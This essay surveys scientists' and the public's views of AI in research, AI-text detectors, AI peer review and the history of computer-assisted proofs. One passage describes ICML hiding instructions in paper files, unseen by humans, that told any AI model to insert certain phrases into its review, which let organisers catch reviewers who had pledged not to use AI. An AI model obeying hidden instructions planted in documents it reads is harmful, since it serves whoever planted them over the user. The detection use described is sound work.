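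Errors by AI-text detectors are another reason for caution. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of them as AI-written, though they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

Newer detectors are probably much better. unslop set its detector to flag only 0.4% of arXiv papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and it then flagged about a third of new papers. But if a third of the papers submitted in September were AI-written, a detector with a 0.4% error rate would still wrongly flag more than 100 of the others. arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspicious papers, but it was wise to require harder evidence before suspending anyone.

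### Can AI do the reviewing?

If AI reduced the work of judging papers as much as the work of writing them, the journal in the example above would have little trouble handling its submissions. In 2025, ICLR tested a modest use of AI in reviewing, with people still making the decisions. An AI privately pointed out vague or mistaken comments to randomly chosen reviewers, and about 27% of those who received this feedback revised their reviews.

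A more ambitious use of AI is to look for mistakes in the papers themselves. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes one attempt in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from mathematics papers on arXiv and search for counterexamples. The model flagged major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only two of 137 papers (1.5%) from August and September, where the earlier rate would have given about eight.

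Gehrunger thinks that authors now run their drafts through an AI and fix the errors it finds. He admits that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments, in which case the same figures would be bad news. Researchers could test which explanation is right by planting known errors in human-written and AI-generated papers. One anonymous commenter warned that authors who check their drafts with an AI could get "buckmastered", after Tristan Buckmaster, who feared that OpenAI had trained a model on his drafts.

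### Has any rule worked?

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports. October is a day longer than September, so daily submissions rose by about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed the growth a little, but one month is too short to tell. Total submissions are also a poor measure of a rule that arXiv introduced to share out moderators' time more fairly. It would be more useful to know whether ordinary authors now wait less.

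The rule for computer science reviews would be easier to evaluate, because other fields can serve as a comparison. Software can also measure the effect of suspensions by counting invented references in papers from before and after May. Sigurðsson doubts that any detection tool will stay useful for long, because the models improve and authors react to what arXiv does.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has the best evidence that a rule against using AI can be enforced. For its 2026 meeting, some reviewers agreed not to use AI. The organisers put instructions in the paper files, invisible to human readers, that told any AI model to include certain phrases in its review. They found the phrases in about 800 reviews by about 500 of these reviewers, and in March they rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers.

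This method does not depend on writing style, so it is fair to people who write unusual English. It caught people who had broken an explicit promise, and the penalty mattered to them. But it works only on reviewers who give the file straight to a model, and next year's reviewers will know to look for hidden text.

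## What do surveys and experiments show about scientists and the public?

The reviewers whom ICML caught had agreed not to use AI but used it anyway. Many other researchers have a milder conflict between their views of AI and their use of it. In the largest recent poll of researchers' feelings about AI, nearly half of respondents were negative, yet most used it.

Surveys are better than petitions for estimating how common opposition is. More than 7,000 people signed the Fields medallists' declaration, but nobody counted the mathematicians who read it and decided not to sign.

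### Disliking AI and using it

In June 2026, Nature published a poll of 1,907 researchers in 75 countries. About 48% felt negative about AI, 30% felt positive and 22% were neutral. 63% thought the risks of using large language models to analyse data and scientific literature outweighed the benefits. But a quarter used some form of AI in their research every day, and only 34% never used it.

At least 14% of the respondents felt negative about AI and used it anyway, since 48% felt negative and only 34% were non-users. The real share is probably larger, because some non-users are presumably neutral or have no need for AI. Nearly 60% of respondents thought they would be left behind without it. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Brisbane, described a "passive push" to use AI. He had used a language model to extract data from published articles, which made his project feasible, but the model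 made mistakes.

Nature advertised the poll on its website, on social media and in a newsletter. Anyone could answer, so there is no response rate, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to take part. The poll is therefore weak evidence that half of all scientists dislike AI, but it is better evidence of how many use it, because surveys by three publishers found similar levels of use. Nature's *AI is saving time and money in research* reports Wiley's survey, *Researcher of the Future* (2025) summarises Elsevier's, and *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) describes Springer Nature's.

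| Survey | Date | Researchers | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 2026 | 1,907 | 66% at least monthly, in research |
| Wiley | August 2025 | About 2,400 | 62% for research or publication |
| Elsevier | August–September 2025 | 3,234 | 58% for work |
| Springer Nature | 2025 | 1,017 | 69% frequently or occasionally, in research or publishing |

Wiley's respondents were much more positive about AI than Nature's. Of the 2,059 who answered questions about AI's effects on their own work, 85% said it made them more efficient and 73% said it improved the quality of their work. In Nature's poll, 23% thought AI was having a positive effect on research, 31% thought the effect was negative, and nearly half said it depended on how people used the tools. In a Cambridge University Press survey of more than 3,000 researchers, 53% expected AI to harm research publishing and 18% expected it to help,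 according to Times Higher Education's *Low-quality and AI-generated papers ‘could overwhelm publishing’* (2025).

These answers are compatible. Many researchers may think that AI helps them and hurts science, and both beliefs could be correct. A scientist who uses AI to write papers faster benefits personally but also gives referees more to read.

Publishers also have a stake in the results. Trivedi and colleagues work for Springer Nature and present their survey alongside the company's new journal for research done with AI.

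### Is opposition growing?

Scientists were more optimistic in older polls. SciPinion, which polls scientists, found that about 70% were somewhat or very optimistic about AI, a share that had barely changed in a year. That poll and Nature's recruited different people and asked different questions, so the gap between the 70% and Nature's 30% doesn't show that optimism collapsed.

Researchers did not become less worried about AI as more of them used it, at least in Wiley's repeated surveys. *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”*, published by Research Information, reports that the share of respondents who used AI tools for any purpose rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who worried about hallucinations, in which a model presents invented information as fact, rose from 51% to 64%, according to Futurism. The 2024 figures come from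 a smaller sample, so part of the change could reflect who answered.

The best sample comes from an older survey about AI. In June 2024, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, two large German research organisations, invited all their employees to take it. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* describes the 6,215 complete responses from researchers as broadly representative of the two organisations. The survey was mainly about who used AI and for what. Repeating it with a few added questions about opposition would be more informative than another open poll.

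### Mathematicians, young researchers and China

In 2025, mathematicians were among the researchers most reluctant to use AI. Wiley found lower use in mathematics, statistics and the humanities than in the physical sciences. Trivedi and colleagues found that few researchers expected never to use AI, but that mathematicians were more likely than others to say so. Public-policy researchers adopted AI more readily. PolicyViz (2026) reported that in spring 2026, 84% of 322 members of an American association for policy analysis had used a general-purpose assistant for their work in the past year, and nearly two thirds used one at least weekly.

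The rising number of statements about AI use in mathematicians' papers suggests that mathematicians have changed quickly since then. But *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a study of those statements, found that language editing and formatting were still the most common uses. A fairly small group of repeat users and institutions accounted for much of the work in which AI contributed to the mathematics itself. The people who post AI-assisted proofs every month may therefore be as unrepresentative of mathematicians as those who have sworn never to use AI.

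Early-career researchers use AI more than senior ones. Springer Nature surveyed 10,480 researchers in March 2026 for a white paper, which it summarised in *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). About 48% of those with under three years' experience frequently used AI to find information and to improve papers, against about 34% of those with 20 years or more. Only 11% of all respondents had institutional funding for their main AI tool.

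Young researchers use AI heavily, but many are not content. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Almost 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October, starting just after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 papers.

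That 70% is alarming, but it doesn't measure how many will leave, because a student whose chance of staying fell from 80% to 75% counts the same as one who has decided to quit. Brandenberger and colleagues sent the survey through departmental mailing lists, and it also spread through group chats, where worried people may have been more eager to respond. They call it an "informal temperature check" and warn against generalising about what mathematicians believe.

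Opinions in the written comments differed widely. One respondent would "strongly prefer to never use AI in math" but felt pressure to keep up with colleagues who did. Another was more productive than ever and more pessimistic about the future. One called the Fields medallists' declaration "stupid and sad", while another was tired of "tenured professors pontificating about the value of mathematical understanding". Whatever they thought of AI overall, respondents largely shared worries about its effects outside mathematics, the strain on reviewing, and unequal access to computing power. Of the 181 who said how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% used their own money.

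Some comments relate to the fear that mathematicians will stop sharing unfinished work. At least two respondents had become reluctant to talk about theirs. A third described a visiting student who heard about an open problem in the respondent's laboratory and later sent its head an AI-generated proof. Nobody has yet measured how common such experiences are.

Comparisons between countries mostly measure how many researchers use AI. Elsevier found the highest use in China, where 69% of researchers had used AI for work. In Wiley's first survey, researchers in China and Germany were the most open to AI, according to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*. Americans made up 38% of respondents in Nature's survey and most of those in Brandenberger and colleagues' survey, so the most negative results may partly reflect American attitudes.

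### What the public thinks

Americans are wary of AI in general but mostly accept it in science. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults conducted in June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. A year later the figures were 52% and 9% (Pew Research Center, 2026).

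Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses, which makes its samples much better than those of an open poll. Of the panel members invited to this survey, 88% took part, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights the answers to make up for this as far as it can.

Pew also asked how big a role AI should play in various activities, and roughly 2,500 people answered each question. The full answers are in Pew Research Center (2025).

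| Activity | Big role | Small role | No role | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% | 14% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% | 16% |
| Providing mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% | 18% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% | 13% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% | 16% |

Only 18% of Pew's respondents wanted to keep AI out of developing medicines. The share who saw some role for it rose with education, from 52% of people who had not gone beyond high school to 85% of those with a postgraduate degree. These questions were about medicines and weather forecasts, which are useful to the public, so the answers may not carry over to AI that proves theorems. Pew also asked them a year before most of AI's famous results in mathematics.

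Most people also didn't have science in mind when they judged AI. Among those who rated its benefits to society as high, 13% gave improvements in health, medicine and research as a main reason, while 41% mentioned efficiency. Those who rated the risks as high talked about lost human abilities, false information, crime and jobs. Pew sorted their answers into more than a dozen categories, none about science.

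This may be why public protest against AI in science is hard to find. Nearly all the letters, boycotts and pledges against it have come from researchers and students. People outside science who oppose AI have other reasons. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) emphasises a growing fear of losing jobs.

### Do people trust a finding less if AI helped?

British adults seem less comfortable than Americans with scientists using AI. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a nationally representative survey of 1,465 people in the UK. While 77% supported public funding for scientific research in general, only 42% supported it when the research involved generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Between 34% and 40% said they would trust the science and the scientists less.

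Support dropped most among people who knew more about science, which seems to conflict with Pew's finding about education. The wording may explain the difference. Pew named a benefit, new medicines, whereas the term "generative AI" may have made well-informed people think of chatbots and invented references. People who know about science may also have supported funding it more strongly to begin with, which left more room for a drop.

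These were opinions about research in general, and there are few experiments in which people judge a real discovery with and without an AI label. The closest evidence is from medicine. In 2024, Moritz Reis and colleagues published two experiments in which about 2,300 people read the same answers to medical questions. Some believed the answers came from a doctor, some from an AI, and some from a doctor using AI. Participants who thought AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic. Pew asked people how they would react if a doctor told them about a promising treatment and they then learned that AI had recommended it. In response, 45% said they would feel worse about what the doctor had told them, 13% said they would feel better, and 41% said their view would not change.

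Other surveys cover related subjects and are easy to mistake for evidence about reactions to AI discoveries. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. But the question was about scientists who work on AI, and people may not view a biologist who uses AlphaFold with the same suspicion. The University of Zurich's *Half of Swiss Population Wary When AI Reports on Science* (2025) is about AI as a source of science news.

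### The cost of admitting it

Authors may reasonably fear that readers will think less of them if they disclose their use of AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested this in 13 experiments, published in 2025 as "The transparency dilemma". In a typical experiment, participants rated how much they trusted someone, such as a professor who graded their work, and only some learned that the person had used AI. Disclosure lowered students' trust in the professor by about 16% and clients' trust in a graphic designer by about 20%.

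Trust still fell when disclosures of AI use were worded more softly or were compulsory. People who liked technology lost less trust, but they still lost some. Schilke and Reimann think disclosure makes people question whether the work was done legitimately. They found that trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use.

Suppose that admitting AI use lowers trust in an author by 10 points and getting caught hiding it lowers trust by 20. An author who cared only about reputation would then do better to hide it whenever the chance of getting caught is below one half. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed the use of AI writing tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). That was about one in 40 of the papers they suspected of using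 such tools. In Springer Nature's 2025 survey, a third of respondents said they had never disclosed their AI use when submitting or publishing.

Mathematicians may be escaping this trap. About 40% of the papers in De Bie's sample reported some use of AI, a far higher share than the Peking researchers found in any period up to early 2025. If Schilke and Reimann are right about legitimacy, the penalty for disclosing AI use should shrink as disclosure becomes normal. But their experiments mostly concerned trust in a person, whereas a referee can judge a paper by reading it. Researchers could test whether disclosure affects referees by sending them the same proof with different statements about AI use and comparing their reports.

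### Watching a machine make mistakes

Psychologists were studying trust in machines long before ChatGPT. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. In several of them, participants used business school applications to predict how well the students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's practice predictions and how far off they were. Others made practice predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the accuracy of the model's predictions or a human's, usually their own.

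The model was more accurate than the people but far from perfect. Participants who had seen it make predictions were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. In a later study, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly.

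Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. Everybody got the same advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

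weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In the first experiment, people moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward advice from an algorithm and 30% of the way toward advice from other people. Someone who guessed 150 pounds and received advice of 170 would move to 159 if the advice came from an algorithm and to 156 if it came from people.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their names suggest. People seem willing to trust an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make one, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform also chose to bet on it.

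Many scientists have seen language models fail for years, so algorithm aversion could explain some of their distrust, including the rise in worry about hallucinations. But Dietvorst's participants were wrong to give up on the model, because it was more accurate than they were. A chemist who stops trusting a chatbot after it makes up a reference may be right to. Biologists kept using AlphaFold after measuring its errors, perhaps because the program marks which parts of a prediction are less reliable.

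Logg and her colleagues also tested national security experts who regularly made forecasts. These experts relied less on the algorithm's advice than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Scientists might behave the same way in their own fields, though a mathematician with a Lean proof can check the machine's work in a way a forecaster can't. None of these experiments is very relevant to objections about credit or control.

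### The MIT preprint

Surveys and laboratory experiments cannot show whether scientists become less happy when AI takes over part of their work. The best way to find out would be to give an AI tool to randomly chosen scientists and compare them with the rest. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint that appeared to describe such an experiment.

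According to the preprint, a large American company gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, with teams getting it at randomly chosen times. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little. The preprint also claimed that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work, because the AI had taken over much of the creative part and left them to evaluate its suggestions.

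Economists and journalists gave the paper a lot of attention. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, and David Autor, both of MIT, praised it publicly. The large gain in productivity it reported seemed to appeal to enthusiasts, and the large loss of satisfaction to critics.

In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked and how the company could have benefited from it so much. They couldn't resolve these questions, so they took them to MIT, which conducted a confidential review. On 16 May, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. MIT did not explain what it had found, citing student privacy.

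Neither the 44% nor the 82% figure can now be used as evidence. Scientists may still dislike having AI do the creative part of their work, as some of the young mathematicians' comments suggest, but the preprint is not evidence that four in five do. A company or university could run the experiment for real by giving an AI tool to half of its laboratories first, asking everyone the same questions before and after, and letting outside researchers see the data.

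## How were earlier computer proofs received?

Most of these surveys are less than two years old, so they can't show how long scientists' distrust of a machine lasts. But in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, and some mathematicians doubted the proof for decades.

The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852 after colouring the counties of England. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof that stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. Wilson (2016) explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that Appel and Haken succeeded by repairing Kempe's approach.

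### How Appel and Haken did it

Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner. If the map has F countries, E borders and V corners, Euler's formula gives V − E + F = 2, and 3V = 2E because every border has two ends. Give each country with k borders a charge of 6 − k. The charges add up to 6F − 2E, which equals 12. Since the total is positive, at least one country has a positive charge and therefore at most five borders.

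Kempe showed that the smallest counterexample cannot contain a country with two, three or four borders. If it did, one could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, swap some colours if necessary, and put the country back. Mathematicians call a piece of map "reducible" if an argument like this works for it. Kempe's argument for a country with five borders, a pentagon, was wrong.

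His successors replaced the pentagon with larger groups of countries, called configurations. They needed a list of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them, and each is reducible, meaning that the smallest counterexample cannot contain it. Such a list would prove that there is no counterexample.

The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch developed discharging, a method for proving that a list of arrangements is unavoidable, meaning that every map contains at least one of them. Suppose a map has no country with fewer than five borders, and no pentagon that touches another pentagon or a hexagon. Each country starts with a charge of six minus its number of borders, and the charges total 12. A fifth of a unit then moves from each pentagon to each of its five neighbours, which leaves pentagons and hexagons with no charge. A country with seven borders starts at −1 and would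 need at least six pentagons around it to become positive, but then two of those pentagons would touch. Larger countries start even lower and cannot become positive either. No country has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible. Every map without countries of fewer than five borders must therefore contain a pentagon that touches another pentagon or a hexagon.

Appel and Haken needed a computer mainly to test whether configurations were reducible. Their program checked whether every colouring of the ring of countries around a configuration could be extended inwards. The ring around a group of four pentagons has six countries and 31 essentially different colourings, while a ring of 14 countries has 199,291.

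Appel and Haken's final argument used 487 rules for moving charge. They and Haken's daughter Dorothea worked through about 10,000 cases by hand, and computers tested some 2,000 configurations in about 1,200 hours. Appel and Haken estimated that a person would need five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations. Lipton (2009) recalls in *the four color theorem* that when someone at Yale asked Haken what kind of computer he had used, Haken said he didn't know, but it was blue.

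Appel and Haken suspected that rivals were close, and Appel was about to leave for France, so they checked the work in five weeks. Laurel Appel went through 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors. She corrected all but 50 of them herself, and the rest took five days to correct. Appel and Haken could easily replace any configuration that turned out to be bad, and Haken was impressed by this "incredible stability".

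### Polite applause

That August, Haken presented the proof to a packed lecture hall in Toronto. Donald Albers, who reported on the meeting, had expected a great ovation, but the audience gave "polite applause". Many mathematicians told him they were uneasy about the computer's role, and some seemed to hope for an error in the printouts.

Others believed the result but disliked the proof. Ian Stewart complained that it did not explain why the theorem was true, and that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Appel agreed that a clean and elegant proof would be nicer. Paul Halmos wrote in 1990 that the proof relied on an oracle, and added, "down with Oracles!" He expected that in a hundred years a first-year graduate student could prove the theorem in a couple of pages.

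The head of one mathematics department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that no first-rate mathematician would now work on the four-colour problem, because they could no longer be the first to solve it, so a "decent proof" might never come. He was partly wrong, because four leading graph theorists took up the problem in 1993, but they also used a computer. The Fields medallists expressed a fear similar to his in 2026, when they warned about fertile ground.

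Reactions to the proof seem to have differed by age. Haken's son Armin lectured on it at Berkeley and found that listeners over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while those under 40 could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation. This is only an anecdote, but the hand calculation was also what later worried experts most.

Credit caused much less trouble than it did over Navier–Stokes. Heesch had worked on the four-color problem for 40 years and was distressed that Appel and Haken had solved it with a method that was largely his. But he later sent Haken his own list of 2,669 reducible configurations. Frank Allaire, who had been close to a proof himself, conscientiously refereed the computer part. Haken told Lipton that he and Appel had done the last 20 percent. Their rivals probably found it easier to be generous because Haken acknowledged the earlier work and everyone could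 see whose ideas he and Appel had used.

### Had experiment entered mathematics?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a deeper objection in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979). He held that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it step by step, but nobody had gone through all the reducibility tests. Mathematicians believed the results because a machine had run a program, much as a physicist believes a reading from an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rested partly on an experiment. He thought mathematicians had changed what they meant by "proof" by accepting the theorem, though he did not want them to reject it.

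Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematical genius named Simon. Simon first proved many results that others could follow. He then began to announce results whose proofs were too long for anyone to check, and the other Martians came to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, although people had better reasons to trust the computer than the Martians had to trust Simon.

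Swart (1980), who had worked with Allaire on the four-colour problem, replied that mathematical truths do not depend on experience, however people reach them. For anyone still uneasy about computer-assisted results, he proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. The philosopher Paul Teller argued that surveyability concerns how people check proofs, not whether something is a proof.

Tymoczko was right that belief in the four-color theorem depended on a physical machine working properly. But belief in a long hand calculation depends on a person who may be tired, and Swart reasonably pointed out that computers do not get tired. A stronger reason for doubt was that the programmers could have made a mistake, which even a reliable machine would repeat.

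### From a simpler proof to a formal one

In the early 1980s, rumours spread that the proof contained a serious error. They probably grew out of a mistake that Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, had found and Haken had fixed in two weeks. Appel and Haken welcomed an invitation to respond, though they thought it "a pity to spike a good rumor". In 1989 they published a book with all the known corrections.

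Some experts still weren't satisfied with the original proof. In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) wrote that using a computer was perhaps a "necessary evil". They were more disturbed by the part checked by hand, which was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. They tried to read the proof, soon gave up, and spent a year making their own along the same lines. Their proof needed 633 configurations instead of 1,482, and 32 discharging rules instead of 487. A person could check the discharging argument in a few months, or a computer could in a few minutes, but the reducibility tests still required a computer.

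One of the four, Robin Thomas, wrote of the theorem a year later, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, that "it is not yet fully understood". Steinberger (2009) gave another proof in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*. It used only configurations that pass the most straightforward test of reducibility, but it needed 2,822 of them.

Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research points out in *Formal Proof* that running the same code many times is weak evidence that it works correctly, because each run repeats the programmer's mistakes. In 2000 he set out to prove formally that part of Robertson and colleagues' code was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. The only solution was to formalize the whole theorem, which he finished doing in 2005 using the proof assistant Coq.

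The computer calculations had attracted the most suspicion, but they were the easiest part to formalize and took a few months of part-time work. The graph theory, which people usually handle with pictures, took a few years. Gonthier had to replace the pictures with an exact structure called a hypermap, and found some new mathematics in the process. Casselman (2008), in *About the Cover*, considers it one of the remarkable features of formal proofs that producing them often makes the original argument much clearer to people.

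Gonthier also reduced how much a sceptic had to read. His first version of the theorem was about hypermaps, and a reader had to understand some 5,000 lines of definitions to be sure that it was about maps. He therefore proved a second version that rests on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines about real numbers. Gonthier writes in a longer account, *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, that people may read the other 60,000 or so lines "for insight or even entertainment", but do not need to check them.

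### Referees who ran out of energy

Thomas Hales, then at the University of Michigan, had a harder time with his referees. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, completed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the pyramid greengrocers usually use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space.

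Balls can be arranged in infinitely many ways, but Hales built on a suggestion by the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth to reduce the problem to a few thousand kinds of local arrangement. A computer then solved about 100,000 optimisation problems to show that none of these arrangements could improve on Kepler's. Hales submitted about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

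The *Annals* appointed 12 referees to check Hales's proof. After four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor Robert MacPherson told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The *Annals* published a shortened account in 2005, and another journal published the full proof the next year. The *Annals* also adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs, under which referees check the human argument as usual and look at how the authors guarded against errors in the code, but don't necessarily check every line.

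Hales wanted more than 99% certainty that his proof was correct, so in 2003 he started the Flyspeck project to write a formal proof, which he expected to take 20 years. He and 21 colleagues completed it in August 2014, mostly with a proof assistant called HOL Light. Checking one part, a large set of inequalities, took about 5,000 hours of processor time. During the project, Hales and several colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof, none of which invalidated it.

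*How to Trust A Mathematical Proof* notes that HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines of code, which people can check by hand. Flyspeck therefore gave readers an assurance that the 12 referees could not, because readers could trust the definitions, the statement of the theorem, and a small program that other people had already used for many other proofs, instead of several gigabytes of specially written programs and data.

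The Kepler referees were probably right about the theorem, and they were right not to certify it. Their refusal led directly to a better way of checking proofs. Sceptics of the four-colour proof had a less direct influence. Gonthier began his project mainly to test what a proof assistant could do, and Robertson and colleagues wrote their proof "mainly for our own peace of mind", but they were all working on problems that earlier doubts had made important.

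### Can a machine replace the conversation?

The strongest attack on machine checking came from computer scientists. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) discussed attempts to prove computer programs correct, but much of their argument is about mathematics. They held that a proof is a message. A mathematician tells a friend about it, sketches it on a blackboard, writes it up and submits it to referees. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it to other fields. The community regards the theorem as established only after all this.

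They supported this view with examples of failed proofs. Kempe's mistake went unnoticed for 11 years. More recently, an American group and a Japanese group had proved contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. A third group eventually supported the Americans. De Millo and colleagues concluded that other mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors.

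"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argued that a formal verification cannot go through the social process by which mathematicians come to trust a proof, because nobody wants to read it. People must therefore believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or not at all. The paper also pointed out that somebody has to turn an informal requirement into a formal one, and no formal method can check that step. It predicted that a verifier's message for large, useful programs "will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

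Many readers were delighted, and one called the article the first in the journal that he had enjoyed since 1973. Others objected in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of letters. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport did not believe that a theorem's correctness should depend on "a general election". He compared a programmer who only tested programs to a geometer before Euclid, who could only try out a theorem on some diagrams.

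W. D. Maurer of George Washington University answered the article point by point. He agreed that nobody can prove that a specification is what the users wanted, but thought that proving the program met it was still worthwhile. He observed that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet programmers trust compilers. He also denied that verifications are too dull to talk about. While driving home once, he had worked out why a colleague's sorting program must eventually stop, and he had rushed back to tell him.

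Maurer hoped for a great collection of computer-checked mathematics, which is close to what Mathlib has become. He also considered having computers find the proofs, and thought the main drawback was that "it takes all the fun out of the game".

De Millo and colleagues replied that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. That was a fair challenge in 1979, but there is good evidence now. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with millions of random programs. They found bugs in every compiler, but none in the formally verified parts of CompCert, even after about six years of processor time looking for them.

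Lipton (2019), who co-wrote the paper, looks back at it in *A Polemical Overreach*. He quotes the editor of a collection of classic papers as saying that a colleague wanted to leave it out for polemical overreach, and that verification is now widely used for hardware designs. Lamport's later note on his *Letter to the Editor* is more balanced. He credits the paper with "some excellent observations" but thinks it drew the wrong conclusions about verification, partly by treating the most naive enthusiasts as typical.

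The sociologist Donald MacKenzie followed these disputes in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), and Wilson takes many quotations from his interviews with Appel, Haken and others. MacKenzie found that people who all wanted rigour meant different things by "proof". Mathematicians usually meant an argument that convinces other experts, while many computer scientists meant a chain of steps that a machine can check. The meaning of "proof" was also one issue in a lawsuit over VIPER, a microprocessor that British defence researchers designed in the 1980s and its promoters advertised as having a proven design. A company that had bought rights to the chip sued in 1991, but it went out of business before a judge could decide.

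MacKenzie's history supports De Millo and colleagues on one point, that people have to agree on what to trust. They were wrong to assume that people therefore had to read each proof. Mathematicians can read a proof checker's small kernel, compare several checkers and argue about definitions, then rely on the checkers for proofs that no one will read.

### What has changed since then

The Lean community accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Older proofs took much longer to gain acceptance.

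| | Four-colour theorem | Kepler conjecture | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1976 | 1998 | 2026 |
| Who found the plan? | Heesch, Appel and Haken, building on Kempe | Hales, building on Fejes Tóth | Claude, with months of guidance from Alpöge |
| What did the computer do? | Tested about 2,000 configurations | Solved about 100,000 optimisation problems | Worked out the argument and wrote it in Lean |
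| Wait for a full formal proof | 29 years | 16 years | None |
| Can experts explain the plan? | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

Planning and checking were never completely separate. Appel and Haken also used a computer to develop their list of configurations, and they reported that in 1975 the program began to combine the tricks they had programmed into it into strategies cleverer than their own. They thought it had surpassed them in some "intellectual" parts of the task. But they had written the program and decided what it should look for, and they could describe the whole approach in a lecture. Mathematicians in 1976 understood the plan, though they doubted the calculation. Nobody can explain the plan behind today's AI proofs, even though mathematicians have good reason to trust the calculations.

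Formal proof has resolved the doubts about programming errors and referee exhaustion. It has also weakened Tymoczko's comparison with Simon, because people can check a Lean proof without trusting the genius or language model that found it. A physical machine still has to run the checker, so his point that computer proofs rely on experiment still applies, but to a much smaller extent, and anyone with doubts can run a different checker on a different machine.

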